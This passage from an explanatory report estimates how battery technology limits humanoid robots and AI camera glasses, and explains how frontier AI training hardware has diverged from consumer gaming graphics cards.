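Better AI chips would not extend that time by much. If the robot's computer took 60 of the 460 watts, a computer that used no power would extend the running time from 5 to 5.75 hours. The rest of the power goes mostly to moving the body. To work an eight-hour shift on one charge, with the same power draw and battery weight, the robot would need a battery that stores 60% more energy per kilogram. At lithium-ion's long-run improvement rate of 4.3% a year, that would take about 11 years.

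The battery trend is therefore a good guide to how long a robot can work between charges, unless designers find a way to make it move with less power, but not to how much work it can do in a day, because it can recharge or swap batteries. A robot that works for five hours and charges for one can work 20 hours out of 24. The Chinese company UBTech says that its Walker S2 can change its own battery in about three minutes. At the average 2026 pack price of 117 dollars per kilowatt-hour, a spare 2.3 kilowatt-hour battery would cost about 270 dollars. Small packs for robots probably cost more than that, but a second battery is still a cheap way to keep a robot working. In a warehouse, price matters more than energy per kilogram, which is important for a rescue robot far from a charger.

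Wearable assistants have an even tighter limit, because glasses can't hold a heavy battery. The camera glasses that Meta launched with Ray-Ban in 2023 lasted about four hours in ordinary use. When Meta added a mode that lets an AI watch continuously through the camera, it said a full charge would last about 30 minutes, an eighth as long. To last a 16-hour day in that mode, the glasses would need 32 times as much energy, or five doublings. At lithium-ion's long-run rate of improvement, that would take more than 80 years.

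But that calculation assumes the glasses will always draw as much power as they do now. Meta's second version, from 2025, lasts up to eight hours in ordinary use, twice as long as the first. Two years of progress in battery cells would have added only about 9%, so most of the gain must have come from a larger battery or lower power use. Glasses can also send the hardest work to a phone or a data centre. The battery then limits how long the assistant can watch and listen, but not how well it reasons.

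### Gaming cards and frontier training

Training a frontier model no longer meets the conditions that training AlexNet did. Developers now use AI accelerators instead of gaming cards. The accelerators have far more memory and much faster links to one another, and a developer who needs more performance can buy more of them or improve the algorithms. Developers also care about the total useful work done by a whole data centre, whereas gamers care about frames per second on one card.

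Epoch AI found that the total computing power of Nvidia's installed AI chips had doubled every ten months since 2020. At that rate, it would have more than quadrupled in the 22 months after the RTX 5090 went on sale, while that card remained Nvidia's best for gaming. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the largest data centre companies had quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4 came out in 2023.

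Consumer and AI hardware still depend on the same suppliers. Prices of Nvidia's gaming cards in South Korea rose by up to 30% in August. *In a troubling sign, Nvidia RTX 50 series prices jump* (Khullar, 2026) links the increase to more expensive memory and to higher prices at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also manufactures Nvidia's AI chips.

Gaming cards could become more expensive whether AI growth is speeding up or slowing down. If AI companies are buying a larger share of chip factories' output, card prices rise while AI training speeds up. If an accident or a trade dispute cuts that output, card prices rise and AI developers may also get fewer chips. To tell these cases apart, a forecaster would need to know how much the factories produced and who bought it.
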